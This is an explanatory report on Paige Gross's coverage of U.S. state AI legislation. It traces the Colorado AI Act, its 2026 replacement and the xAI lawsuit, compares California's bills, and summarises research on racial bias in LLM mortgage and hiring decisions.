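# Paige Gross's reporting on comprehensive state AI bills and algorithmic discrimination laws

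## Who is Paige Gross, and what problem do the laws in these articles address?

Paige Gross is an American journalist who covered technology policy for States Newsroom, a nonprofit network of statehouse news outlets, while state legislatures were writing their first broad laws on artificial intelligence. Those laws mainly address the risk that software used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home will disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or disability. The Colorado AI Act of May 2024 was the first comprehensive AI law in the United States, meaning that it sets duties for AI systems across many sectors. Gross wrote about that law, similar bills in other states, and an attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing such laws.

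### The reporter and the articles

Gross studied journalism and history at Temple University and covered breaking news and crime for two years. In June 2019 she joined Technical.ly, a technology news site in Philadelphia, and stayed for four years before taking the national technology beat at States Newsroom. CIO Dive, a trade publication for corporate technology managers, hired her in April 2026 (Roush, 2026, *CIO Dive hires Gross to cover enterprise tech and AI*). Her CIO Dive author page, *Paige Gross*, listed 121 articles by early November 2026. The latest are mostly about how companies such as Yum Brands and Heineken use AI.

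The States Newsroom network publishes an article on its own site, and state outlets then run it under their own names, sometimes days later, so what look like several articles are often one. A States Newsroom author page in Virginia gives 14 October 2024 as the date of an article that first appeared on 10 October, and 23 July for one from 18 July. An Arizona law firm credits the October article to the Arizona Mirror, with the headline reordered as *Signs of perpetuating historic biases emerge*. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, has more copies in its *Paige Gross* archive.

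These are Gross's pieces that bear on comprehensive laws or algorithmic discrimination, by original date where the record gives it:

- **18 July 2024.** In *States strike out on their own on AI, privacy regulation*, Gross sorts existing state AI laws into seven groups and introduces Colorado's new law.
- **10 October 2024.** *As AI takes the helm of decision making* covers evidence of bias in lending, hiring and court software.
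- **October 2024** (23 October in the Virginia listing). "Department of Labor releases AI best practices for employers" covers voluntary federal guidelines, meant in part to protect workers from discrimination.
- **13 May 2025.** *California v Colorado* compares one broad law with a series of narrow ones.
- **15 May 2025.** *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years* covers the proposed federal moratorium.
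- **4 November 2026.** "What does a midterm power shift mean for AI policy?", for CIO Dive, returns to the politics of regulation after the congressional elections.

Route Fifty also carries Gross's articles on police use of facial recognition and city guidelines for municipal employees, but those cover rules for a single use or workplace.

### One refused mortgage

In July 2024, Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative in Delaware, asked Gross how she could appeal if an algorithm's mistake led a bank to refuse her a mortgage.

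Under the 2024 Colorado law and similar bills, the refusal is a *consequential decision*, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Decisions about jobs, insurance, housing and health care count too. The software is a *high-risk AI system* if it makes the decision or is a substantial factor in making it. The company that built or substantially modified the software is the *developer*, and the bank that uses it is the *deployer*.

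*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful different treatment of, or impact on, people in a protected group. Software treats people differently if it reads an applicant's race, or infers it from a name, and refuses the applicant for that reason. Software that never receives an applicant's race can still have a different impact, refusing Black applicants more often because it relies on a credit score or zip code that past discrimination helped to shape. Gross's short definition in the July 2024 article refers to different treatment, while the one from May 2025 refers to discriminatory outcomes.

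### The October 2024 article

Gross's October article gives the fullest account of the problem in these reports. It opens with a Lehigh University experiment in Pennsylvania that had chatbots assess mortgage applications. The chatbots recommended rejecting more Black applicants than otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested higher interest rates for the Black applicants they approved. At a low credit score of 640, they approved 95% of white applicants and fewer than 80% of Black applicants. Donald Bowen, a Lehigh finance professor and co-author of the study, told Gross that a bias built into such a system could spread across a bank's many dealings with its customers.

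Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explained how the more ordinary systems work. A programmer defines a question and feeds in facts such as income and credit history, and the algorithm returns an answer such as "approved". Wellman saw a sign of trouble when a system wrongly denies credit to some groups more often than to others.

Gross then asks how borrowers of color could fare worse if lenders do not collect race data and tell their algorithms to ignore race. Bowen answers that other data carry the same information. Discrimination in jobs and housing affects credit scores, and zip codes reflect redlining, the historic practice of restricting lending in poor and nonwhite neighborhoods. Gross's question is wrong on one point, since lenders do collect race data so that their fairness can be checked later, though the law bars them from using it in the underwriting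 decision.

The article also gives two examples from hiring. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over a tool that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has mental health issues, was at the time suing the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims in that suit (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*).

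Courts' use of risk-assessment scores is another example. Karianne Lisonbee, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a law that forbids relying on these scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions without human review. She told Gross that Utah lawmakers were not fully confident that the tools were objective and reliable.

When discussing remedies in the October article, Gross lists four states with laws against algorithmic discrimination: Utah, California, Illinois and Colorado. The law listed for Colorado is SB 21-169, a 2021 law on insurers. The list omits the Colorado AI Act, which Gross had described in July, because it repeats the July article's discrimination category and Gross had put the act under oversight bodies. Someone who read only the October article would not learn that the broadest law on its subject already existed.

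Bowen wanted firms to audit their systems regularly and keep people involved in decisions. Wellman hoped for federal standards that companies could certify their models against.

### What the Lehigh study measured

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, began with 1,000 real applications from 2022, which lenders had disclosed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They made six versions of each, 6,000 in all, by labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then recommended whether to approve each application and at what interest rate.

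They then fitted a regression of the form

y = β₁ × CreditScore + β₂ × Black + φ + u

where y is the model's recommendation, φ absorbs everything particular to the underlying loan, and u is the error. Because versions of one loan differ only in score and race label, β₂ isolates the effect of the label. For approvals it came to −0.085. Black applicants were 8.5 percentage points less likely to get an approval, about the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. (Gross wrote that white applicants were "8.5% more likely" to be approved, which turns a gap in percentage points into a ratio.) Suggested interest rates were 35 basis points higher for Black applicants, or 0.35 of a percentage point. Both gaps widened for weaker applications.

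Those headline figures describe one of the six models Gross names, and the results differed a good deal among them. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both groups. But all of the models charged Black applicants higher interest rates on average.

Adding one sentence that told the model to use no bias in making the decision removed the approval gap but only reduced the interest-rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. Gross reported that this version of the experiment "saw virtually no discrepancies", which is true of approvals but not of interest rates. A prompt that cited fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

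The race label is the least realistic part of the design, since a lender would not normally give it to the software. A later version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), replaced the label with names that Americans associate with Black or white people. The approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points and the rate gap to 10 basis points. When the applicant's city was the only clue to race, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was too small to detect.

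The race label does not seem to have been a proxy for real credit risk. In a separate sample of 1,000 loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. Yet when a borrower was labeled Black, the model suggested an interest rate about 43 basis points higher, even after controlling for credit score, debt and loan size relative to the property's value, according to conference slides for *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026).

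### What tests of newer models found

The Lehigh results date from 2024, and the January 2026 slides still relied on models from two years earlier. Other researchers found similar gaps in models of the same period. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told five downloadable models available in July 2024 the applicant's race, and minority applicants tended to get worse terms. They argued that instructing a model to avoid bias may mask the bias without removing it.

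Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, with more than 24,000 pairs per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by at most 3.01 points. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports race effects in loan approval for two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B, both of which favored minority applicants.

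The most recent of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on lending, hiring and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. An applicant's place in the list affected rankings about as much as any demographic cue did. The lending test was too coarse to rule out a small penalty when models ranked applicants side by side.

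So the large gap that Gross reported should not be quoted as a fact about current AI. But the gap has fallen less than it seems, because Gao's team and Vohra and Ravikiran signaled race by name alone. Their results should be compared with the Lehigh work's 1.3-point gap for names, not its 8.5-point gap for a stated race. Equal outputs also don't prove that a model has lost the association. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no gap in mortgage decisions between Black-associated and white-associated names, but amplifying racial information inside the model could still reverse decisions.

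A larger limit of all these audits, and one that matters more for the laws, is that they cannot detect the mechanism Bowen described to Gross, in which the credit score itself carries the effects of earlier discrimination. They test for different treatment by holding the score and income fixed and changing only the indication of race. A model that passes every audit could still have a discriminatory impact.

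Lenders might also use AI for tasks other than approving loans. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026), a Columbia University benchmark, tests models on mortgage paperwork, such as matching deposits to payroll records. Conte's *In a New Test, AI Mortgage Assistants Got Nearly 1 in 4* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked three leading models which deposits might be of foreign origin, the models flagged 13.3% of those linked to English names and 77% of those linked to non-English names. Such an error could delay an application or cause it to fail, even if no model recommended refusing it.

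### How Gross reports

Gross relies mainly on interviews, supplemented by public testimony, official statements and bill counts. She mostly quotes legislators, academics, lawyers and policy analysts. Companies that build or use the software appear much less. The October article quotes nobody from a bank, an AI developer or Workday. It also presents the Lehigh experiment as a simulation of how financial institutions are using AI, but omits the researchers' caution that lenders were unlikely to adopt such a simple setup.

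The other articles give business objections more room, though often indirectly. In July 2024, Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Denver company Thumper.ai, called Colorado's law well-intentioned but asked whether it shifted attention from actual discrimination to the risk of it. In *California v Colorado*, two lawyers in private practice, Ryan Thompson and Arsen Kourinian, explain why companies found the law too broad or too vague. The piece on the moratorium is more lopsided. It takes supporters' views from congressional proceedings, while its longest run of quotations comes from a critic, Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. Gross adds a letter from 40 state attorneys general and comments from two Democratic legislators, one of which had appeared in her article two days earlier.

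None of the four main articles endorses a bill in Gross's own voice. Any sympathy shows in which speakers Gross chooses and who gets the last word. Griffith ends the July article with a call to study the technology and talk about it honestly, Wellman ends the October article with a case for standards, and Hall ends the moratorium article by accusing Congress of abdicating its responsibility.

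## What did Gross report about the Colorado AI Act, and what became of it?

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act on 17 May 2024, and its main duties were to take effect on 1 February 2026. Colorado has never enforced them. Legislators delayed the start, a lawsuit then led to a pause in enforcement, and in May 2026 the state enacted a narrower replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gross's articles of July 2024 and May 2025 cover the law's first year.

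### Gross's account of the law

In the July 2024 article, Gross introduced the act as one of the most sweeping in the country, with guardrails for companies that "develop and use AI". Her more detailed description mentioned only developers, who she wrote had a responsibility to avoid creating algorithms that could be biased against certain groups. She wrote that instances of algorithmic discrimination "need to be reported" to the attorney general. She also wrote that Colorado had "just signed into effect" the law, but did not mention that its duties were more than eighteen months away.

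In the May 2025 article, Gross gave the February start date and correctly reported that developers must give deployers a description of their systems and the risks of discrimination. But Gross again described the law as making developers responsible for protecting consumers. Neither article explains what an employer or bank that uses the software must do, although the statute's longest section sets out those duties.

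The omission matters most for Krista Griffith's question about how to appeal a refused mortgage. Her question comes just after the July article's passage on Colorado, but the article doesn't mention that the state's new law gave people a right to appeal such decisions. The article also misleadingly lists the act under oversight bodies, though the act created none.

### One hiring tool under the 2024 act

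The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave developers and deployers separate duties. If a software company sold a tool that scores job applications, and a Denver hotel chain with 400 employees used the scores to choose whom to interview, the software company would be the developer and the hotel chain would be the deployer.

The tool would have counted as a high-risk system even if a manager made the final choice. The act defined a "substantial factor" as something generated by an AI system that assists in a consequential decision and could alter its outcome, including a score used as a basis for the decision. The act exempted systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", but the lawyer Arsen Kourinian complained to Gross that it didn't define the term. Sorting applications by date would probably have qualified for the exemption, but scoring them would not.

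The software company had to use "reasonable care" to protect Coloradans from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This is less strict than Gross's wording suggests, because a company that took sensible precautions would have met this duty even if its tool turned out to be biased. As Logan Cerkovnik worried, the duty concerned risk, but only the risk of treatment or impact that was already unlawful.

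The company also had to give the hotel chain documentation on:

- the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses
- the type of data used to train it
- its limitations, including risks of discrimination
- how the company had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it
- how a person should monitor the tool in use

It could withhold trade secrets, but it had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks.

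The hotel chain had its own duty of reasonable care. It needed a risk-management program that was reasonable given its size, the sensitivity of the data and a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework. It had to complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification to the tool. The assessment had to analyze the risk of discrimination, list the steps taken against it and describe how the chain monitored the tool. The chain also needed a separate annual review to check that the tool was not discriminating.

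Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the program and the assessments if they met certain conditions, including not training the tool on their own data. They still owed applicants reasonable care and the notices described next.

Before the decision, the chain had to tell the applicant that it was using the tool, and for what purpose. It had to give a rejected applicant the main reasons, including how much the score contributed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Applicants refused a mortgage had the same rights, except at banks whose regulators already imposed equivalent rules on high-risk AI, including regular audits.

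If the annual review found that the tool was unlawfully screening out applicants over 50, the chain had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The developer, by contrast, had to disclose known or reasonably foreseeable risks to both the attorney general and every known deployer. It had 90 days from the day its own testing showed that the tool had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or from the day a deployer sent a credible report.

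Gross's phrase about reporting "instances" therefore fits deployers but is incomplete for developers, the companies her paragraph describes. However, a merely foreseeable risk did not start the developer's reporting deadline. The act also did not require the hotel chain to tell the developer what it had found, so a warning to other employers might have depended on the chain volunteering that information or on the developer's own tests.

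Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it, but kept any claim under existing discrimination law.

### The presumption for companies that complied

If the attorney general sued the hotel chain, the chain could benefit from a *rebuttable presumption*. The court would presume that the chain had used reasonable care if it had complied with the section of the act that applied to it and with the attorney general's rules. The attorney general would then have to prove otherwise, for example by showing that the chain's own assessment had flagged low scores for older applicants and that managers had ignored the finding.

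Read literally, the act required a company to show reasonable care before a court would presume it, because the section the company had to comply with included the duty of reasonable care. Legislators presumably meant the more specific duties, such as assessments and notices, and the act allowed the attorney general to clarify the point by rule.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, praised the act as a "limited but crucial step forward" but wanted the presumption removed. It argued that the presumption might make discrimination claims harder to prove, and that other civil rights laws generally have nothing like it. That objection does not hold for claims under those other laws, such as an applicant's suit under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, because the presumption applied only to enforcement actions by the attorney general and, under the act's text, did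 not affect any other claim.

The objection is stronger in cases brought by the attorney general, the only kind the act allowed. A company can produce thorough paperwork without making its tool any fairer. Still, there is a reasonable argument for the presumption. "Reasonable care" is vague, and a company that looks for bias creates evidence that others may use against it. Giving companies some legal credit for checking makes them more likely to check, and the attorney general could still win by showing that the work was a sham.

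EFF's other main complaint, that individuals could not sue, is stronger. It argued that no agency has the resources to pursue every violation. It gave the example of biometric privacy, where Illinois and Texas grant similar rights on paper but people in Illinois are far better protected because they can sue. Colorado's later budget gives this concern some support. The 2026 replacement law came with $46,190 for the attorney general's department in its first fiscal year, on the assumption that the work would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

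### From the signing to the delay

Gross reported that when Governor Polis signed the act, he said parts of it might need to be amended to be more specific. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader and a sponsor of the act, worked with industry and civil groups on a bill to amend it, SB 25-318, but the legislative session ended on 7 May 2025 without agreement. Rodriguez told States Newsroom that talks would continue through the summer, with the aim of a policy "that protects consumers without stifling innovation."

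Gross's account ends with the act due to take effect unchanged in February 2026. The information below comes from the statutes, court records, law firms and other news outlets.

Polis called a special session in August 2025 and supported postponing the law, according to StateScoop, a news site on state government technology. Legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that legislators had agreed on nothing else.

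A working group set up by Polis produced a new draft in March 2026. Under the draft, developers would be liable for discriminatory results when a customer used a tool as designed, and deployers would be liable when they modified or misused it (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). In late April, with about three weeks of the session left, no legislator had introduced a bill based on the draft.

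### The xAI lawsuit

By then the act was also being challenged in court. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, due process, equal protection and the clause that gives Congress power to regulate interstate commerce. The company alleged that the law would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

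One provision xAI objected to was an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the company said wrote discrimination into law. The exemption was narrower than that quotation suggests, because it covered only systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. It would have let the hotel chain advertise more widely but not score applicants differently by race.

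The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), this was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. The government argued that deployers would adjust their systems by demographic group to avoid liability for unequal results. The act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal results, though a company can hardly check for discriminatory impact without comparing groups. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

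Instead, all sides asked for a pause, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from opening investigations or bringing cases over violations of the 2024 act, or of any replacement enacted in the same session. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has not yet requested. The order's wording does not limit the bar to violations by xAI.

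The company must file that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. Bloomberg Government reported that passage of a replacement law could also start the 28 days, but under the order, the period starts in either case when the attorney general adopts final rules.

### What replaced the act

On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals the 2024 law and replaces it with a new one. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the bill had broad bipartisan support. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor.

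The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Its duties apply when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The hotel chain's tool would still be covered. The law keeps the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but only if they neither generate a prediction or inference about a person nor materially influence the decision, which partly addresses Kourinian's complaint.

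| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developer and employer must use reasonable care | No new duty |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Employer must have both, with some relief for small employers | Neither |
| Before the decision | Notice to the applicant, with a description of the tool | Notice to the applicant; a prominent public posting is enough |
| After a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation of the tool's role within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
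| On discovering discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Effect of compliance | Presumption of reasonable care in the attorney general's cases | No defense to claims under other laws |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The biggest change, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) observed, is the end of the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. CFO Dive reported that the new law drops all references to the term. But discrimination by software remains illegal. The 2026 act confirms that people can sue both developers and deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended. The act also voids contract terms that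 would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts.

Human review is more clearly defined than before. The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the tool's output. A rejected applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but the right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores.

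These rights help a person who suspects a mistake in their own case. They are much less useful against the problem Donald Bowen described to Gross, where a tool disadvantages a group through data that look neutral. Detecting that pattern requires comparing many decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. The 2024 act required deployers to look for such patterns every year. Under the 2026 act, an applicant who suspects a pattern like this must sue under older laws and find the evidence during the case.

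### Where the law and the lawsuit stand

The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and the 2026 act does not postpone the old duties beyond 30 June 2026. On a literal reading, the 2024 act was therefore in force for the second half of 2026. This has made little practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 act and the court order prevented that. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the act "never implemented".

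Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, data correction and human review by 1 January. The office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center testified at the hearing and joined two other advocacy groups in asking for stronger rules.

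In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for companies to have more time, at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general had kept the January date and promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around.

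For now, the court order protects companies more firmly than that promise does. It also covers the replacement, which became law in the same session. If the attorney general adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to request an injunction, and the attorney general will be unable to act on violations until two weeks after the court rules on the request. The existing order pauses only enforcement, and companies' duties still begin on 1 January, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay the law's start.

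As of 16 November 2026, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no amended complaint. The company will probably need to rewrite its case, because the new law has neither the duty of care nor the diversity exemption that the company challenged. Its claim that Colorado unlawfully compels speech could survive in some form, since developers must still give their customers documentation.

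## How did Gross compare other states' bills, and how did lawmakers work together?

In *California v Colorado*, Gross presents the two states as alternative models for legislators elsewhere. Colorado had passed one law covering many industries, while California had passed a series of laws on particular uses of AI. This accurately described the laws in place in May 2025, but California's legislators had also tried to pass a broad law, and the text that other states copied began in Connecticut.

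### One broad law or many narrow ones

Ryan Thompson, a technology lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told Gross that a single law gives everyone the same framework, terms and obligations. But a broadly written law risks reaching too far and being hard to apply. Thompson thought narrower laws might be clearer about specific parts of the industry. Arsen Kourinian, of the law firm Mayer Brown, said a law like Colorado's could look like over-regulation that lets other countries get ahead. But he described California, which handles AI piecemeal without a comprehensive law, as "left in the limbo".

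Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, defended the piecemeal approach. She said that California usually legislates step by step and that a bill that is too broad may lose its focus. She would have preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass a good one.

Yet Bauer-Kahan was also sponsoring the Automated Decisions Safety Act, which was about as broad as Colorado's law. Gross notes the resemblance but doesn't ask how the bill fits with a preference for small steps. No one in the article mentions that narrow laws leave gaps, which is their main drawback for the public. For example, a law on hiring software wouldn't help the refused mortgage applicant Krista Griffith described.

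### SB 1047 was a different kind of bill

Gross's main example of a broad California bill is SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Gross's own description shows that the bill differed from Colorado's law, although the article calls it "similar." SB 1047 would have required safety tests on costly AI models to find out whether they were likely to lead to mass death, endanger infrastructure or enable severe cyberattacks. It would not have addressed a cheap hiring tool that rejected older applicants.

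*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, separates the two kinds of bill. Bills like SB 1047 regulate a technology and place most duties on its developers, while Colorado's law regulated the use of AI in certain decisions, regardless of what the technology cost to build.

California and New York enacted laws on the most powerful AI models in 2025, according to Brennen (2026) in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. Those laws left out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a full shutdown capability. By contrast, California's broad discrimination bill has never become law.

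Gross also writes that a large majority of Californians supported SB 1047, including 64% of voters who work in the tech industry. She doesn't say who conducted or commissioned the poll, how many tech workers took part or what the question was. The 64% is weak evidence without those details, because support for a complicated bill can depend heavily on how a pollster describes it. The figure appears between remarks by Teri Olle, whose advocacy group, Economic Security California, helped develop the bill, but Gross doesn't attribute it to Olle.

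### The Automated Decisions Safety Act

Bauer-Kahan's bill is the proper comparison with the Colorado AI Act. Its first version, AB 331, dates from January 2023, before that law existed. Axios reported that AB 331 would have required annual impact assessments and notices to the people affected, and would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination. A second version, AB 2930, failed in 2024, and Bauer-Kahan introduced a third, AB 1018, in February 2025.

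EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) described AB 1018 as similar to the Colorado act. The bill would have required companies to test their systems, tell people when they used one for an important decision, and explain the decision afterward. Gross reported on 13 May 2025 that the bill had advanced out of the Assembly that month, but it was still in committee. The Assembly passed it on 2 June by 50 votes to 16, according to the legislative record in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*.

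The bill then stalled in the Senate when Bauer-Kahan held it back just before the September adjournment. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the tech industry's concerns had helped stop it.

The bill returned in August 2026 in a much weaker form. The new version dropped the detailed impact assessments and third-party audits, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) by OCBC, an Orange County business group. It mainly required developers to give their customers instructions and technical information. The group called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill.

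GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) reproduces the bill's text as amended on 28 August. Under this version, a bank that used software to help decide on a mortgage would have had to disclose this, though a general notice on its website would have been enough. The bank would have had 30 days after refusing an applicant to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant could have asked which personal characteristics the software assessed and which factors mattered most, and could have appealed. The attorney general and certain other public bodies could have sued over violations.

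This was close to what Colorado had settled on three months earlier. Both texts gave individuals notice, an explanation and a review of the decision, but left out the assessments meant to find discrimination across many decisions.

Even this version failed. On 30 August the Senate moved the bill to its last stage before a floor vote. The session ended the next day, as the law firm Wiley noted in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), and the record shows no Senate vote. It was the second year of a two-year session, so supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

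### What California passed instead

Newsom did sign several narrower bills on 30 September 2026. Unions had pressed for nine AI bills and won seven, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect in July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer must notify the worker. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that no other state has such a ban. Governor Newsom vetoed a different version in 2025. Another new law, AB 1883, restricts workplace AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji,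 2026) counts both laws among the year's wins for EFF's side.

SB 947 illustrates Thompson's point about clarity, because an employer can easily tell which decisions it covers. But while it protects employees facing dismissal, it does not protect rejected applicants such as Derek Mobley, who sued Workday. Its main requirement, human involvement, also does not guarantee fairness, because a manager who corroborates a biased score may share the bias. The worker would then have to rely on older discrimination laws.

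But California's gaps are smaller than its list of AI laws suggests. Gluck and colleagues point out that the state's privacy agency has also written rules on automated systems that make significant decisions about consumers.

### What the bill counts measure

Gross's July 2024 article reports more than 300 state AI bills in the first six months of that year and nearly 60 existing laws in 28 states. Its categories build on earlier research by Rachel Wright, a policy analyst at the Council of State Governments.

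Under those categories, Gross lists laws on collaboration and oversight in 15 states, data privacy in 12, elections in eight, transparency in four, discrimination in four, schools in two and computer-generated sexual images in two. The two largest groups hardly regulate AI, because the first consists mostly of councils and study groups and the second of general privacy laws, such as the one Griffith sponsored in Delaware. The count of 28 states with AI legislation therefore included states that had no rules for uses such as a bank's lending software.

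Later counts are higher, but they measure different things. *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, gives the total for 2024.

| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | More than 300 | Bills introduced (National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted by Gross) |
| All of 2024 | Nearly 700 | Bills introduced (MultiState) |
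| 2025, to mid-May | At least 550 | Bills introduced in 45 states and Puerto Rico (National Conference of State Legislatures, quoted by Gross) |
| 2025, to October | 210 | Bills that could affect private companies' AI (Gluck and colleagues) |
| All of 2025 | 159 | Laws enacted (Brennen) |
| January–June 2026 | 109 | Laws enacted (Brennen) |

In Brennen's count, the best like-for-like comparison, states had enacted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025, compared with 109 a year later, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Legislators remained interested, however. They introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck told the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

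Only about 11% of the 210 bills in Gluck's count concerned high-risk AI or automated decisions, as Colorado's law does, and no state enacted a new standalone law of that kind in 2025. The overall totals therefore don't show how Colorado's approach was faring.

### The multistate working group

Gross wrote that many legislators were looking to California and Colorado for inspiration. Colorado's law was modeled on SB 2, a 2024 Connecticut bill by Democratic state senator James Maroney that failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Maroney had also set up the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, through which legislators could share bill texts.

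Neither *California v Colorado* nor the July 2024 article mentions the multistate working group. The councils and working groups discussed in the July article operate within single states. Griffith tells Gross that she looks forward to studying AI in "a working group", but doesn't say which one. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* gives the fullest account of the multistate group.

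Maroney announced plans for a multistate group of lawmakers in May 2023, and more than 60 legislators began meeting that September. By late 2024 the group had over 200 members from at least 45 states and a bipartisan steering committee, which Maroney chaired. The Future of Privacy Forum, which takes money from corporations and foundations, convened the group. Meetings alternated between expert briefings and closed discussions among lawmakers. The idea for the group came from earlier work on state privacy laws, when technology companies complained about having to follow different rules in each state. Maroney also cited the Lehigh mortgage study, which opens Gross's October 2024 article, as a reason to act.

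The group wanted common definitions that each state could adapt. The hardest to settle was how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, describe three options. Suppose that a manager at the Denver hotel chain reads each applicant's score and then chooses whom to interview:

- **Facilitating the decision.** This is the lowest threshold. The scoring tool counts, but so might software that merely schedules interviews.
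- **Substantial factor.** The tool counts because its score could change the outcome. Maroney's bill introduced this phrase, and Colorado adopted it.
- **Controlling factor.** This is the highest threshold. The chain could argue that the manager was in control, even if the manager always followed the score.

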